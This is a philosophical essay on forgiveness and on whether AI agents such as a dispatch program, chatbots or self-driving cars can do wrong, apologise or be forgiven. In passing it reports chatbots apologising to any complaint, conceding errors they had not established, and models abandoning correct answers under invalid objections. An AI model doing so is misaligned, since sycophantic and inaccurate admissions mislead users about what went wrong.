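Pamela Hieronymi gave an influential version of this account in 2001. She thinks a wrong that nobody has retracted continues to threaten the victim, because it implies that it is acceptable to treat her that way. Resentment, on this view, is a protest against that implication. Once the wrongdoer has apologised, the victim can revise her judgment that the past act is a present threat, and her resentment then ends. A pill that removed the feeling would not produce forgiveness, because it would not change the victim's judgment.

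This account works best when forgiveness is private. Suppose a man hears from a neighbour that the friend who once cheated him is deeply ashamed, and stops being angry for that reason. Even if he has said nothing to the friend and does not want to see him, it is natural to say he has forgiven him. The account works less well for people who give up their anger for their own peace of mind. Therapists often recommend this and call it forgiveness, and the philosopher Luke Russell has argued that even a forgiveness pill makes sense.

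On a different account, forgiving means giving up hostile treatment. Leo Zaibert thinks a forgiver gives up further punishment but may still feel strong resentment. For example, a woman whose brother wrecked her car might stop demanding money from him and stop mentioning the accident at family dinners, although it still makes her angry. She seems closer to forgiving him than she would be if she felt calm but kept making him pay. Many philosophers reply that a victim can forgive a burglar and still want him to serve his sentence, if only for the safety of others.

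Macalester Bell thinks wrongdoing is bad mainly because it damages relationships, and that forgiveness is basically a way of repairing them. This describes two friends who make up after a betrayal well, but it fits less well when a woman forgives a violent former partner and never sees him again. Most philosophers think people can forgive without reconciling. Bell accepts that people can forgive the dead, and argues that they do it by valuing what was good in the relationship. Before the call, B's sister and the dispatcher had no relationship except as resident and public servant, so there is little to repair except her trust in the service.

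Other philosophers think that forgiveness changes what the wrongdoer owes. Dana Nelkin argues that a wrongdoer incurs a special personal obligation to the victim, and that forgiving releases him from it. Christopher Bennett treats forgiveness as a *normative power*, the ability to change people's rights and duties by an act such as making a promise. Both ideas fit the case of a guilty friend who keeps apologising and bringing presents until the person he hurt says "I forgive you" and means it. Russell objects that people also forgive wrongdoers who have already made full amends or who have died, when there is no debt to cancel. *Forgiveness and Negative Partiality* (2024) offers a variant that may avoid this objection. On this view, a victim gains a special permission to give the wrongdoer's interests less weight than other people's, and she gives it up when she forgives.

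These accounts can be combined, and some philosophers think that "forgiveness" covers several practices with no common core. The differences would still matter to B's sister in version 3 if she wrote to the service to say that she forgave it. She would be reporting a change in her feelings on Hieronymi's account, but on Nelkin's she might be releasing the service from further amends to her. She could not release it from correcting its records on either account, because it also owes that to other second-language callers.

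### Whether the wrongdoer must repent

Gubler describes a long dispute between conditional views, which make forgiveness depend on something the wrongdoer does, and unconditional views, which do not. Charles Griswold requires remorse and an apology, and Per-Erik Milam requires the victim to see a change of heart in the wrongdoer. One argument for such conditions is that a victim who forgives without them fails to respect herself or to take the wrong seriously. Others, including Eve Garrard and David McNaughton, think a victim may always forgive, perhaps because the wrongdoer is a fellow human being. Lucy Allais thinks forgiveness is like a gift, which a victim may always give but a wrongdoer can never demand.

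Beglin (2021), in *Unconditional Forgiveness and Normative Condescension*, adds an objection that the person being forgiven could raise. Odette cancels dinner with her friend Akeem for the third time, and they argue about whether her worries at work excuse her. A few days later she decides he was right, but before she can tell him, he leaves a message saying he forgives her. Even though she agrees that she was in the wrong, Odette might reasonably find this presumptuous, because Akeem has settled a question about their friendship without waiting to hear what she thinks. Beglin allows that unconditional forgiveness can still do good.

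This dispute depends partly on what forgiveness means. If forgiving means giving up punishment and pressure, it is risky to forgive an ambulance service that denies its fault, because the service may underrate the next second-language caller too. If forgiving is only a change of feeling, B's sister could forgive the service and still campaign for it to test its records.

### The puzzle about trade-offs

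All four accounts normally assume that there is a culpable wrong to forgive. Together with the descriptions of versions 1 and 2, this creates a puzzle:

1. Forgiveness fits only when somebody is to blame for a wrong.
2. In version 1 the choice was justified, and a justified choice is not wrong.
3. In version 2 nobody was to blame for the mistake, even if the choice was wrong.
4. So forgiveness does not fit version 1 or version 2.

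Only version 3 remains a candidate. In *A Change of Heart*, Gamlund (2009) calls the first premise the standard view and attributes it to Jeffrie Murphy, among others. In Murphy's example, an attacker whose victim bloodies his nose in self-defence has nothing to forgive, because the blow was right. Someone hurt by a person who is not responsible for his actions has no more reason to resent him than to resent a storm.

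Gamlund illustrates the role of excuses with a driver who hits and kills a girl. Her family has something to forgive if he knew he was driving dangerously fast, but not if his car spun on a patch of ice that nobody could have predicted. Version 2 is like the accident on the ice. Version 3 is closer to the speeding case, except that the driver knew about the risk, while the ambulance service didn't know about the fault in its records but should have. Gamlund calls the driver's kind of fault recklessness and the ambulance service's kind negligence. Both are grounds for blame, so there is something to forgive in either case.

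The simplest response to the puzzle is to accept its conclusion. One reason to do so is that forgiving an innocent person can insult her. In another of Beglin's examples, Kim tells her parents she is bisexual, and they throw her out of the house. Months later they contact her to say they forgive her. Beglin thinks Kim is right to be offended, partly because her parents treat it as settled that she did something wrong and give her own view no weight. A dispatcher who did exactly what she should have in version 1 might also hear "I forgive you" as an accusation.

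Some philosophers think that forgiving an innocent person is impossible. Others think it is possible but inappropriate, as punishing an innocent person is. The puzzle is about whether forgiveness is appropriate, so its conclusion holds on either view.

Ordinary speech seems to count against the conclusion. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus asks God to forgive his executioners because they do not know what they are doing, which sounds like forgiving people because they have an excuse. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that a full excuse leaves nothing to forgive, but a partial one can be a reason to forgive the blame that remains. On this reading, the executioners' ignorance reduces their guilt without removing it. This argument doesn't make forgiveness possible in version 2, where the dispatcher has a full excuse.

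### When the right act is still a crime

Those who believe in moral dilemmas can reject the second premise, because they think the best available act is sometimes wrong, but they still have to explain why anyone is to blame for it. If a person got into the dilemma through her own fault, others can forgive her for that earlier act. In the dispatch case, B's sister might forgive officials who had cut the ambulance fleet without good reason. But if bad luck created the dilemma, blaming the person seems to mean faulting her for not doing something that nobody could have done. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether people can be forgiven for wrongs in a dilemma that was not their fault. Anyone who says they can be forgiven has dropped the requirement that forgiveness involve blame.

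Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, describes a person who seems to be guilty because he did the right thing. A politician has won office by opposing a colonial war, and has often condemned torture. When he arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate peace, he learns that a captured rebel leader probably knows the location of bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. He orders his officials to torture the man. Walzer thinks that this may be what the politician ought to do, but that he has committed a moral crime and is now guilty. This is the problem of *dirty hands*, whose central idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes as a conflict between correct political action and profound moral norms.

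For Walzer, the politician's guilt is more than feeling terrible, because it rests on his belief that torture is always wrong. Walzer compares two members of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. One soldier thinks the execution is right but hates killing, and the blanks spare him guilt that he does not deserve. The other, who is like the politician, believes that the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comforted him, Walzer says, we could be fairly sure that he did not hold his belief seriously.

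Walzer thinks that a moral rule still stands after someone has rightly overridden it. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he justifies his cruelty but also admits to it. Robert Nozick had suggested that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. Walzer regards this duty as close to guilt, but a person can owe reparations without being guilty. The hiker who burned the cabin owner's furniture owes him money, yet few people think she is guilty of anything. Someone who rejects Walzer's view can therefore accept that the politician owes his victim a great deal but deny that he is to blame.

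The politician is still more plausibly guilty than the hiker or the dispatcher in version 1, because he deliberately had a man tortured to get information. The dispatcher did not use B, and A would have benefited just as much if B had never called. Walzer contrasts his politician with a soldier described by St Augustine, who is sad about killing in a just war but does not think it wrong. The dispatcher is more like this soldier. In his later writing on war, Walzer limited dirty hands to emergencies that threaten a community's survival, so the idea applies even less to an ordinary night at a dispatch centre.

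If the politician is guilty, forgiveness could be appropriate. Walzer says the politician's victims might absolve him when they see the good result, but history cannot. The people living in the apartment buildings have reason to be grateful to him, but he did not wrong them. Walzer finds in the sociologist Max Weber the idea of a tragic hero who atones for his crimes by suffering in private. He rejects this idea because such a man decides for himself how much he will suffer. Walzer thinks a definite crime calls for a definite penalty, and once the politician has undergone it, his hands are as clean as human hands can be.

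A penalty of this kind would not depend on the victim, who could still refuse to forgive a politician who had served it in full. Among later work on dirty hands, Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* discusses the view that a responsible politician should respond by suffering. It cites Stephen de Wijze, who thinks that such guilt reflects real conflicts within morality and is not a primitive leftover. If these views are right, the politician may have reason to want forgiveness, but the man he had tortured may still have no reason to give it.

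### Forgiveness without blame

Gamlund uses a version of Walzer's case to argue that forgiveness can sometimes be appropriate even when nobody is to blame. In his version, the politician authorises the torture of a suspected terrorist's innocent wife to make her husband reveal where a nuclear bomb is.

Gamlund begins with justifications that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, a man breaks a promise to take his wife to dinner because his mother is ill and needs him. His wife would be selfish or unfair to reject this reason, so she has nothing to forgive. The torture case is different because serious moral theories disagree about it. An act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing, would approve of the politician's order, while others would say that nobody may torture an innocent person. Gamlund argues that the woman in this case may reasonably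 reject the politician's justification and may then claim that there is something to forgive.

This argument could apply to version 1. B was in slightly more danger than A, so B's sister could reasonably say that the service should help whoever is in the most danger. But if she is right, the choice was not justified, and she can already forgive it on the standard view. If she is reasonable but mistaken, the dispatcher did nothing wrong, and forgiving the dispatcher would be based on an error. To avoid this objection, Gamlund would have to say that an act is fully justified only if those it harms could not reasonably reject it. A dispatcher who chose well in 1,000 conflicts a year might then need forgiveness from every family that preferred another defensible rule.

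Gamlund also argues that a moral dilemma leaves a remainder, which makes room for apology and forgiveness. This argument is more convincing in the torture case than in version 1. The politician did something terrible to the woman on purpose, and an explanation would hardly be enough. In version 1, the most plausible remainder is a duty to explain the decision. B's family can accept the explanation, criticise it, or say they don't need one, all without treating the dispatcher as a wrongdoer.

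Gamlund also argues that people can forgive themselves without having been at fault. Someone with an excuse may feel agent-regret, and someone who makes a justified choice in a dilemma may feel what he calls *tragic-remorse*. A dispatcher who kept reproaching herself after version 2 might well need to stop. Gamlund would call this self-forgiveness, whereas a defender of the standard view would say that she needs to accept her innocence. The published version of his argument, *Forgiveness without Blame*, describes all these cases as involving limited responsibility. That is true of excuses, but it seems wrong for justifications, since the politician knew what he was ordering and why.

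The disagreement is partly about words. Gamlund thinks "forgiveness" has several overlapping meanings, so he can agree with Murphy about the central cases and still use the word more widely. But the disagreement also affects what people can ask of each other. If forgiveness fits version 1, the dispatcher has some reason to ask for it and B's sister can refuse. Her refusal would leave a grievance standing against a person who did what she ought to have done. This is a good reason to keep the standard view for version 1, even for someone who thinks Gamlund is right about torture.

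### Believing that one did wrong

Haji (2026), in *Normative Requisites of Forgiveness and AI Agency*, changes the first premise in another way. He argues that forgiveness requires that the offender "takes herself to have done wrong" or to be blameworthy, not that she actually did wrong or is blameworthy.

To support this, Haji appeals to *Frankfurt examples*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a scientist has secretly put a device in Ann's brain that would make her lie to Bob if she were about to tell him the truth. She decides to lie for selfish reasons, so the device never does anything. Ann could not have avoided lying, but she seems just as blameworthy as any other liar.

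One could argue from this example to Haji's conclusion as follows. If Ann's lie was wrong, she ought not to have lied, and if "ought" implies "can", she could have avoided lying. She could not, so her lie was not wrong. But if Ann is ashamed and apologises, Bob can surely forgive her. Forgiveness therefore does not require an actual wrong, although Ann does believe she did wrong. If blame requires an actual wrong, the same reasoning shows that Ann only needs to believe she is to blame in order to be forgiven.

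Others may find it more obvious that Ann did wrong than that people do wrong only when they could have acted otherwise. They can then conclude that Bob is forgiving a real wrong, so the example doesn't refute the standard view.

Haji's wording could be clearer about whose belief matters, but he most naturally means the offender's, because a victim who forgives does not usually think that she herself did wrong. On this reading, a dispatcher in version 1 who wrongly believed that she had failed B would meet Haji's condition. But in version 3, B's sister could not forgive a manager who saw nothing wrong with ignoring the records, however willing she was. Defenders of unconditional forgiveness would reject this result about the manager.

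Neither kind of belief makes forgiveness fitting. If the victim's belief were what mattered, B's sister could forgive the dispatcher in version 1 by mistakenly thinking that the service had made an error. She may sincerely forgive a dispatcher who did nothing wrong, just as people can sincerely fear a harmless spider, but that doesn't make her forgiveness fitting. Haji also presents these beliefs only as necessary conditions, so forgiveness may not fit even when they are met.

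Haji does not think this change makes forgiveness secure. *Determinism* is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including people's choices. If it is true, perhaps nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and by the reasoning about Ann, no act would be wrong. People could still believe they had done wrong, but they would always be mistaken. He then summarises the conditions an AI agent would have to meet before anyone could fittingly forgive it.

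### What B's family can do instead

If forgiveness does not fit versions 1 and 2, B's family still has other ways to respond. An essay in The Point describes how Greek and Roman societies often settled offences without the remorse and repentance that forgiveness now implies. An offender could restore the injured person's dignity by paying compensation or showing deference, or the injured person could discount the offence because it was unintentional.

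Compensation and respect are appropriate in version 1. The service can give the explanation it owes and perhaps pay something towards the funeral, and the family can accept both without anyone admitting fault. The family can also tell the dispatcher that she did what she should have done, which may help her more than forgiveness would. If they think the service should help whoever is in the most danger, they can campaign to change the rule. They may also be angry with the city for buying too few ambulances, and they could forgive it if it was at fault.

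In version 2, the fitting response is to excuse the dispatcher, who could not have known that the report of B's symptoms was false. The caller who gave the report may have been careless, and then the family would have something to forgive. If the caller was doing their best in a panic, they have an excuse too. They may still feel terrible about the false report, much as Williams's lorry driver did about the child, and the family can help by telling them that it was not their fault.

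On the night of B's death, nobody in the family knows which version they are in. Beglin distinguishes forgiving from moving on. Someone who moves on can leave open what happened and whether it was wrong. If a friend's joke hurts you and you aren't sure whether you are being too sensitive, you can let it go, but forgiving him would assume that he did something wrong. B's sister can likewise decide not to pursue the service for now, and change her mind if a review finds the faulty records.

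She could also say, "Whatever happened, I forgive you." Some philosophers would deny that this is forgiveness, because she does not yet believe there was a wrong. If it is forgiveness, and if Nelkin is right that forgiving releases the wrongdoer, she may have given up a claim to amends before learning she had one. The service should therefore tell her what its review found before it asks for her forgiveness.

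## Whether an artificial agent can be forgiven, and by whom

In version 3 of the dispatch case, B's sister has something to forgive the ambulance service for, because the service could have found the fault in its records. It is harder to say whether she could also forgive the program. Michael Nagenborg, a researcher at the University of Twente, raised a similar question in 2020. According to Science in the News, a Harvard University site, he imagined a self-driving car killing someone you love and asked whether you could forgive the car, as you might be able to forgive a human driver.

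Because it is hard to imagine forgiving a robot, Nagenborg concluded that people should be cautious about holding robots responsible, and that if somebody did sincerely forgive one, it would mark a change in how people see them. One reason for caution is that blame can normally end in forgiveness. A driver who kills a child through carelessness can admit it, serve a sentence, and hope that the parents will one day forgive him. If nobody could ever forgive a self-driving car for the same thing, blaming it could not end this way. The parents might stop being angry with the car after some years, but that would not be forgiveness, since people also stop being angry about storms.

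Whether the change that Nagenborg describes would be an insight or a mistake depends partly on a dispute that Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace through the debate about machines. Some philosophers think that an agent is responsible if it has certain capacities, such as control over what it does, and that attitudes like resentment are at best a guide to whether it has them. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in his 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" that people's practices of holding one another responsible settle who is responsible.

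Suppose that in forty years most bereaved families sincerely forgive the cars involved. On the capacities view, all of them could be wrong, whereas on Strawson's view their forgiveness would help to make the cars responsible. Strawson's view seems to make responsibility too easy to create, because a majority could not make toddlers responsible just by blaming them. Oimann and Tollon report that Strawson's followers usually answer this problem by adding that the attitude has to be fitting. Both sides therefore need to explain what a car would have to be like for forgiveness to be fitting.

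### Conditions for forgiving an agent

According to Haji, it is fitting to forgive an AI agent only if it meets the conditions for doing wrong and for being to blame. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) explains both in detail. It distinguishes *deontic moral agents*, whose acts can be morally wrong, from *responsible moral agents*, who can also be to blame for their wrong acts.

| Condition | What it involves | Required for |
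|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | acting from beliefs, desires and intentions | wrongdoing and blame |
| Moral concepts | some grasp of ideas such as wrongness | wrongdoing and blame |
| Control | noticing moral reasons, seeing them as reasons, and changing course because of them | blame |
| Moral understanding | knowing why an act is wrong and how moral reasons are connected | blame |

A lion that kills a gazelle acts intentionally, but it has no concept of wrongness, so it does nothing wrong. Lennie, a man with a cognitive impairment in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, has that concept. He kills animals and eventually a woman without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks Lennie's acts are wrong but Lennie is not responsible for them.

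A machine like Lennie could wrong B, but on the standard view of forgiveness B's sister could not forgive it, because it would not be to blame. Parents do tell small children "I forgive you." They may be showing the child how forgiveness works, or the child may be partly to blame, which is possible if, as Semler accepts, responsibility comes in degrees. Forgiveness in the full sense applies more readily to an older child who hits a classmate than to a toddler who does.

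Consciousness is not on the list, and Semler argues, against Véliz, that a system could be fully responsible without feeling anything. Haji would add the requirement that the offender take herself to have done wrong. To meet it, a machine would need a belief about itself, such as the belief that *it* had wronged B. Representing the fact that somebody wronged B would not be enough.

The dispatch program's estimates are a little like beliefs and its rule is a little like a goal, but the program has no concept of wrongness. It compares 40 points with 35 as it might compare two delivery times. On Semler's account, it cannot do wrong, even in version 3, so it cannot be to blame. The same is probably true of the driving software in today's cars. If so, the car that Nagenborg describes has done nothing that needs forgiving.

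Language models come closer to having moral concepts. One test of whether an agent has a concept is whether it can use the concept in new combinations. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Language models easily use words like "cruel" and "unfair" in new combinations, which is some evidence that they have moral concepts. Semler nevertheless concludes that existing models lack these concepts, and that they do not act at all because they have no mental states.

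Semler also doubts that language models have the kind of control that blame requires. In one experiment, researchers gave models a psychological test that presents a dilemma and asks which considerations matter most. They likened GPT-4's score to those of graduate students. Semler replies that similar dilemmas were probably in the training text, and that a model can name a moral reason without having chosen its answer for that reason. In another study, models often gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections.

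Some of this evidence is dated, since the latest model it covers is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. The failures at multiplication and planning that Semler cites are weak evidence about newer models. Her doubt about reasons is harder to dismiss, because a model trained to please its raters could give excellent moral answers for the wrong reason. But researchers should be able to test for this, since Semler explains control partly in terms of what an agent would have done if the reasons had been different. They could change a morally important fact in a request, keep the answer that the user hopes for the same, and see whether the model changes its advice. A model that did so reliably would have a good claim to some control. Today's most capable language models plausibly have moral concepts and respond to some extent to moral reasons, but no system clearly meets all four conditions.

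### Whether blame opens the way to forgiveness

People might have reason to blame a system that is not blameworthy. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) defends this view for systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which it takes from the philosopher Christian List. Such an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems are minimal agents, but Semler denies this. Toddlers and many animals are also minimal agents, so minimal agency does not show that something can be blameworthy.

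They examine what blame does for people and ask which of those functions it could still serve if its target were a machine.

| What blame does | Whether it works with an AI system |
|---|---|
| Gives the guilty what they deserve | Probably not, because blame does not seem to harm the system |
| Changes future behaviour | Yes, if the system learns from blame or engineers act on it |
| Starts a conversation about what happened | Yes, at least among people |
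| Protests against the treatment | Yes |
| Shows what the blamer values | Yes |
| Adjusts a relationship | Yes, to a large extent |

Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who blames the car stands up for her own safety and shows others that she cares about theirs, even if the car cannot understand her. People likewise condemn slaveholders who died long ago. They conclude that there is a pro tanto reason to blame such systems, and add that the usual objection to blaming the blameless, that it harms them unfairly, seems not to apply to a machine. They accept that blaming a machine can distract people from a designer or company that is at fault, and that this can outweigh the reason to blame it.

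List compares AI systems with *group agents*, such as companies, which can also make decisions without being individual human beings. He suggests that assets or insurance could back an AI system, so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. Altehenger and Menges extend the comparison to blame. During the Euro 2020 football tournament, a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a stadium in Munich and injured two spectators. A donor might have responded by giving less for a while, and could respond similarly to a program that had chosen a very inefficient use for her donations. Altehenger and Menges argue that the program need not consist of people, as Greenpeace does, for this response to make sense, because owners also change how they treat a pet that hurts them.

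None of this shows that a machine can be forgiven. The pedestrians might stop protesting after a software update, but only because they would have nothing left to protest about. The donor might start relying on the program again because it now works. If blame does not harm the program, she does not spare it any harm when she stops blaming it. Pamela Hieronymi thinks forgiveness involves revising a judgment about a wrongdoer, and each of these uses of blame can end without anyone doing that.

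Altehenger and Menges argue that what blame achieves can give people reasons to blame machines. But they call blame "fully appropriate" only when it is also fitting and deserved, which they think requires a blameworthy target. They also note that it is unclear whether language models can ask for forgiveness or be forgiven. A similar argument about forgiveness could give B's sister a reason to say "I forgive you" to the dispatch program, but it would not make forgiveness fitting.

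Some philosophers think an agent can be blameworthy even if it doesn't understand morality, as long as its conduct expresses ill will or too little concern for others. The car that puts speed above pedestrians' lives might meet this lower standard. The dispatch program would not, even in version 3, because it gave a point of survival the same weight for every caller, and its mistake was in estimating how many points B stood to gain.

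The comparison with companies is also weaker for forgiveness than for fines. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can do everything that guilt does in a person. It can recognise that it was responsible, examine its failures, compensate the victims, and change whatever led it to go wrong. Semler accepts this but thinks that when a company spills oil into the sea, people also want somebody to feel bad about it.

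If B's sister forgives the ambulance service in version 3, she forgives an organisation whose managers may be ashamed of not having checked the records. Semler makes a similar point about juries. A jury as a group is not conscious, but its members are, and we can expect each of them to feel the weight of a mistaken verdict. The dispatch program has no members who could feel such things on its behalf.

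### Apologies from machines

Apology and forgiveness often go together, so an agent's ability to apologise might show whether it is the kind of thing people can forgive. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) uses a common classification of how people account for their actions. Someone who apologises admits that she did the act, that it was wrong, and that she is responsible for it. Excuses, justifications and denials each omit one of these admissions.

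An honest human dispatcher would offer B's family a justification in version 1 and an excuse in version 2. In version 3, the people who should have checked the records owe an apology. A program could print the same words, but "I am responsible" would be false if the program could not be responsible for anything.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz collect real examples in *Chatbot apologies*. In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot said that it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the topic had been, and promised to provide correct information. When a user asked Google's Gemini why its story about a surgeon had assumed that the surgeon was a man, Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype. By Kureha's standard, Copilot's opening words were closer to sympathy,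 like telling somebody you are sorry they had a bad day, while Gemini's answer has all three parts of an apology.

Magnus and colleagues compare such messages with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind. The requirements include accepting blame for the particular wrong, naming the principle broken, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. Few human apologies meet all of them, so a chatbot's failure to do so does not prove that it cannot apologise. Magnus and colleagues give two further arguments that it cannot.

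One problem concerns language. An apology is an act, like a judge's verdict, so the speaker needs the right standing as well as the right words. She also needs attitudes about herself. If a friend says "I am angry", you learn that she is angry, but repeating her words would not make you angry. Magnus and colleagues think that a chatbot's "I" is an echo of this kind. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs, though they acknowledge that other philosophers are less doubtful. They think standing and first-person attitudes would remain a problem even for a chatbot that had beliefs.

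Their other argument concerns moral agency. People who accept an apology assume that the speaker can be held to a commitment to behave better. A chatbot that remembers nothing from a conversation cannot keep a promise it made there, and whether its successor behaves better depends on the developer. Some chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which weakens the point about memory. But Magnus and colleagues also observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did that might be polite or timid, but you could learn little from her apologies about what she thought she had done.

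Magnus and colleagues argue that users would generally gain nothing from treating such apologies as a useful fiction. A fiction can help people learn true things. When a friend tells you to look above Orion's belt, you can find the right stars without believing in a hunter in the sky. In the same way, a user might learn about the world by pretending that a chatbot makes statements. But a user who pretended that it apologised would, they argue, only be imagining things about the chatbot. They make an exception for a chatbot that apologised more strongly for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could learn something from its apologies about what had gone wrong.

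Many writers say that chatbots produce *bullshit* in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made with indifference to whether they are true. Magnus and colleagues think this charge does not strictly fit apologies, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. Their own objection is that a chatbot is also indifferent to whether its apology does what apologies do, such as taking responsibility and repairing trust. They consider extending Frankfurt's term to apologies that ignore the record of who wronged whom. The original charge may fit apologies better than they allow, because on Kureha's account every apology includes claims about what happened. Copilot, for example, accepted that it had given a wrong answer before it had any information about what the question was.

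If machines cannot really apologise, it may be wrong to make them appear to. Kureha worries mainly that a robot's apology leads people to hold the robot responsible, which hides its makers' responsibility and deprives them of a chance to improve it. Even if the robot sends its developers an error report, the person who hears the apology cannot tell whether anyone will fix the fault. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech, Microsoft apologised, and Kureha thinks it was right that the apology came from the company rather than the bot.

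Studies find that people hold robots responsible to some extent when asked, so Kureha doubts the reply that people know the robot's responsibility is a fiction, just as film-goers know that a monster is not real. But he does not think that all robot apologies are wrong. When the android Erica apologises for failing to hear what somebody said, nobody behind Erica has done anything seriously wrong, and a misunderstanding about who is responsible does little harm. People also apologise for things that are not their fault, and some businesses hire out agents to apologise on their clients' behalf. Kureha therefore judges each case by how serious the human failure was and how far the listener will believe that the robot is to blame. He adds that copying people's habit of apologising too much might not be a good idea.

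By these tests, the dispatch program should not apologise for version 3 in its own name. It could still deliver an apology from the service, perhaps for failing to check its records for second-language callers. That apology would belong to the service, as it would if a postman had brought it. At least on unconditional views, a person who refuses to apologise may still have the standing to be forgiven. But if something cannot accept responsibility for an act, neither its apology nor its silence gives B's sister a reason to forgive it.

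### Copies and corrections

Suppose a future dispatch program met Semler's conditions, and three copies of it were running on the night B died. All three had the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to change how the program responds. One copy took B's call. The service later found the fault, retrained the program on better records, and replaced all three copies. If B's sister wanted to forgive the program, it is not obvious which thing she would be forgiving.

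| Candidate | Connection with the choice | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The copy that took B's call | It made the choice | It no longer runs |
| The shared weights | They explain the choice, and all three copies had them | They may survive in an archive |
| The retrained program | It has never dealt with B | It runs without the fault |
| The dispatch system through all its versions | One of its copies made the choice | It continues for as long as the service treats it as one system |

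People forgive someone for what she did, which suggests that the copy that took the call is the one to forgive. If two human dispatchers learned the same bad habit from the same teacher, and only one of them dealt with B, B's sister would have nothing to forgive the other for. But the complaint in version 3 is also that the program underrated second-language callers every time, whichever copy answered. A caller who wanted to forgive that pattern would need to think of the copies as one agent, and their shared weights are the best reason to do so.

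The weights are an odd thing to forgive. They do nothing while stored in an archive, and if another city used the same file, its copy would have the same fault but would have had nothing to do with B. If B's sister forgave the weights, she might have to forgive that copy too.

After retraining, the program no longer does what it did to B, but whether this resembles repentance depends on how the change came about. Suppose a human dispatcher underrates second-language callers. She learns about the problem on a training course, thinks back to B, and realises with shame what she did. Another dispatcher with the same fault has an operation that improves his estimates overnight, and he never thinks about B. Both are now safer dispatchers, but only she has repented. Ordinary retraining is like the operation. Magnus and colleagues make the same point about chatbots when they write that better performance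 after an apology does not indicate a change of heart.

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could change a machine. A human supervisor could read the complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints by itself. Learning from complaints looks more like repentance because the victim's protest changes the system directly. However, a system that adjusted to every complaint would also learn from unfair ones. Semler sees a similar gap between machines and children. Children also learn from praise and scolding, but as they grow up they become able to question the principles they were taught.

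A more convincing case would be a program that found the fault itself. It might compare its estimates with hospital records, find that it had underrated second-language callers, and list the people affected, including B, with an explanation of why B's ranking was wrong. If it then changed how it ranked callers because of what it had found, the correction would include a judgment about the past. B's sister could respond to that judgment, which ordinary retraining does not give her.

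Correcting a program by retraining it could also replace the agent that did the wrong. The amount of change does not settle whether the old agent survives, because people who repent can change a great deal and remain the ones who did the wrong, since they remember it and accept that it was theirs. The retrained program has a connection to B only if the service gives it one, for instance by letting it read B's entry. Without that, it is more like a new employee who has taken over someone else's job. B's sister could perhaps forgive the old version as people forgive the dead, provided that the old version had been to blame.

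Companies survive much larger changes. An ambulance service might replace all its staff over thirty years and still owe compensation for something it did at the start, because the law and its own records connect it with its past. A government could give software similar continuity by registering each dispatch system under one name, requiring insurance of the kind List suggests, and making every new version answerable for its predecessors' decisions. B's family would then know whom to ask for money and an explanation, but they would not have found anyone who regretted what happened.

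Semler thinks that if an artificial moral agent had no feelings, people could wipe or reprogram it without wronging it, because nothing they did could make its life worse. She also thinks that wiping or reprogramming it would not be enough in some roles. If a military commander wrongly sends a soldier into a very dangerous battle without support, people want the commander to feel bad, and correcting the commander's future decisions would not satisfy them. The same may be true for B's sister, because retraining protects the next caller but her grievance is about B.

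### Who could forgive

In version 3, the service wronged B most, and B is dead. Nagenborg's question is also about a dead victim, though he puts it to the person left behind. B's sister lost someone she loved because of a fault that the service could have found, and she can forgive the service for the wrong it did her. It is less clear whether she can also forgive it for what it did to B. If B had survived and refused to forgive, she could not have overruled that refusal. She may know what B would have wanted, but she would only be reporting B's likely attitude.

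Other second-language callers can forgive the service for the risk it exposed them to. The program underrated them too, so even those who got an ambulance ran a greater risk of being passed over than they should have. Residents who were never at risk from the fault can be angry about it, but they have nothing of their own to forgive. A mayor who announced that the city had forgiven the service would be speaking for people who had not been asked. The mayor could pardon the service by canceling a fine, or rely on it again by restoring a contract, but neither would be forgiveness.

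The victims might also have a complaint that does not depend on any error. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. On this view, letting a machine decide could be an injustice even if experts agreed with its decision. Semler also thinks it is wrong to hand moral decisions to AI systems, however accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

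If either argument is right, B's family may have something to forgive in version 1 after all. The wrong would be letting the program decide, and the people who could be forgiven for it are those who put the program in charge. The dispatch case is difficult for this view, though. If the program ranks callers faster or more accurately than a person could, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and many callers would probably prefer the better odds. The service might reply that people did own the decision, because they chose the greatest-gain rule and accepted responsibility for its results.

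A system might also try to forgive itself. When a person forgives herself, she has usually accepted that she did wrong, tried to make amends, and stopped holding it against herself. Each step needs something that the dispatch program lacks. Ronald Arkin's robot had a guilt variable, and an engineer could make such a variable fall to zero after thirty days, but this would not be forgiveness because the change would depend only on time passing. A model trained not to dwell on its mistakes has not forgiven itself either, because it may never have held anything against itself.

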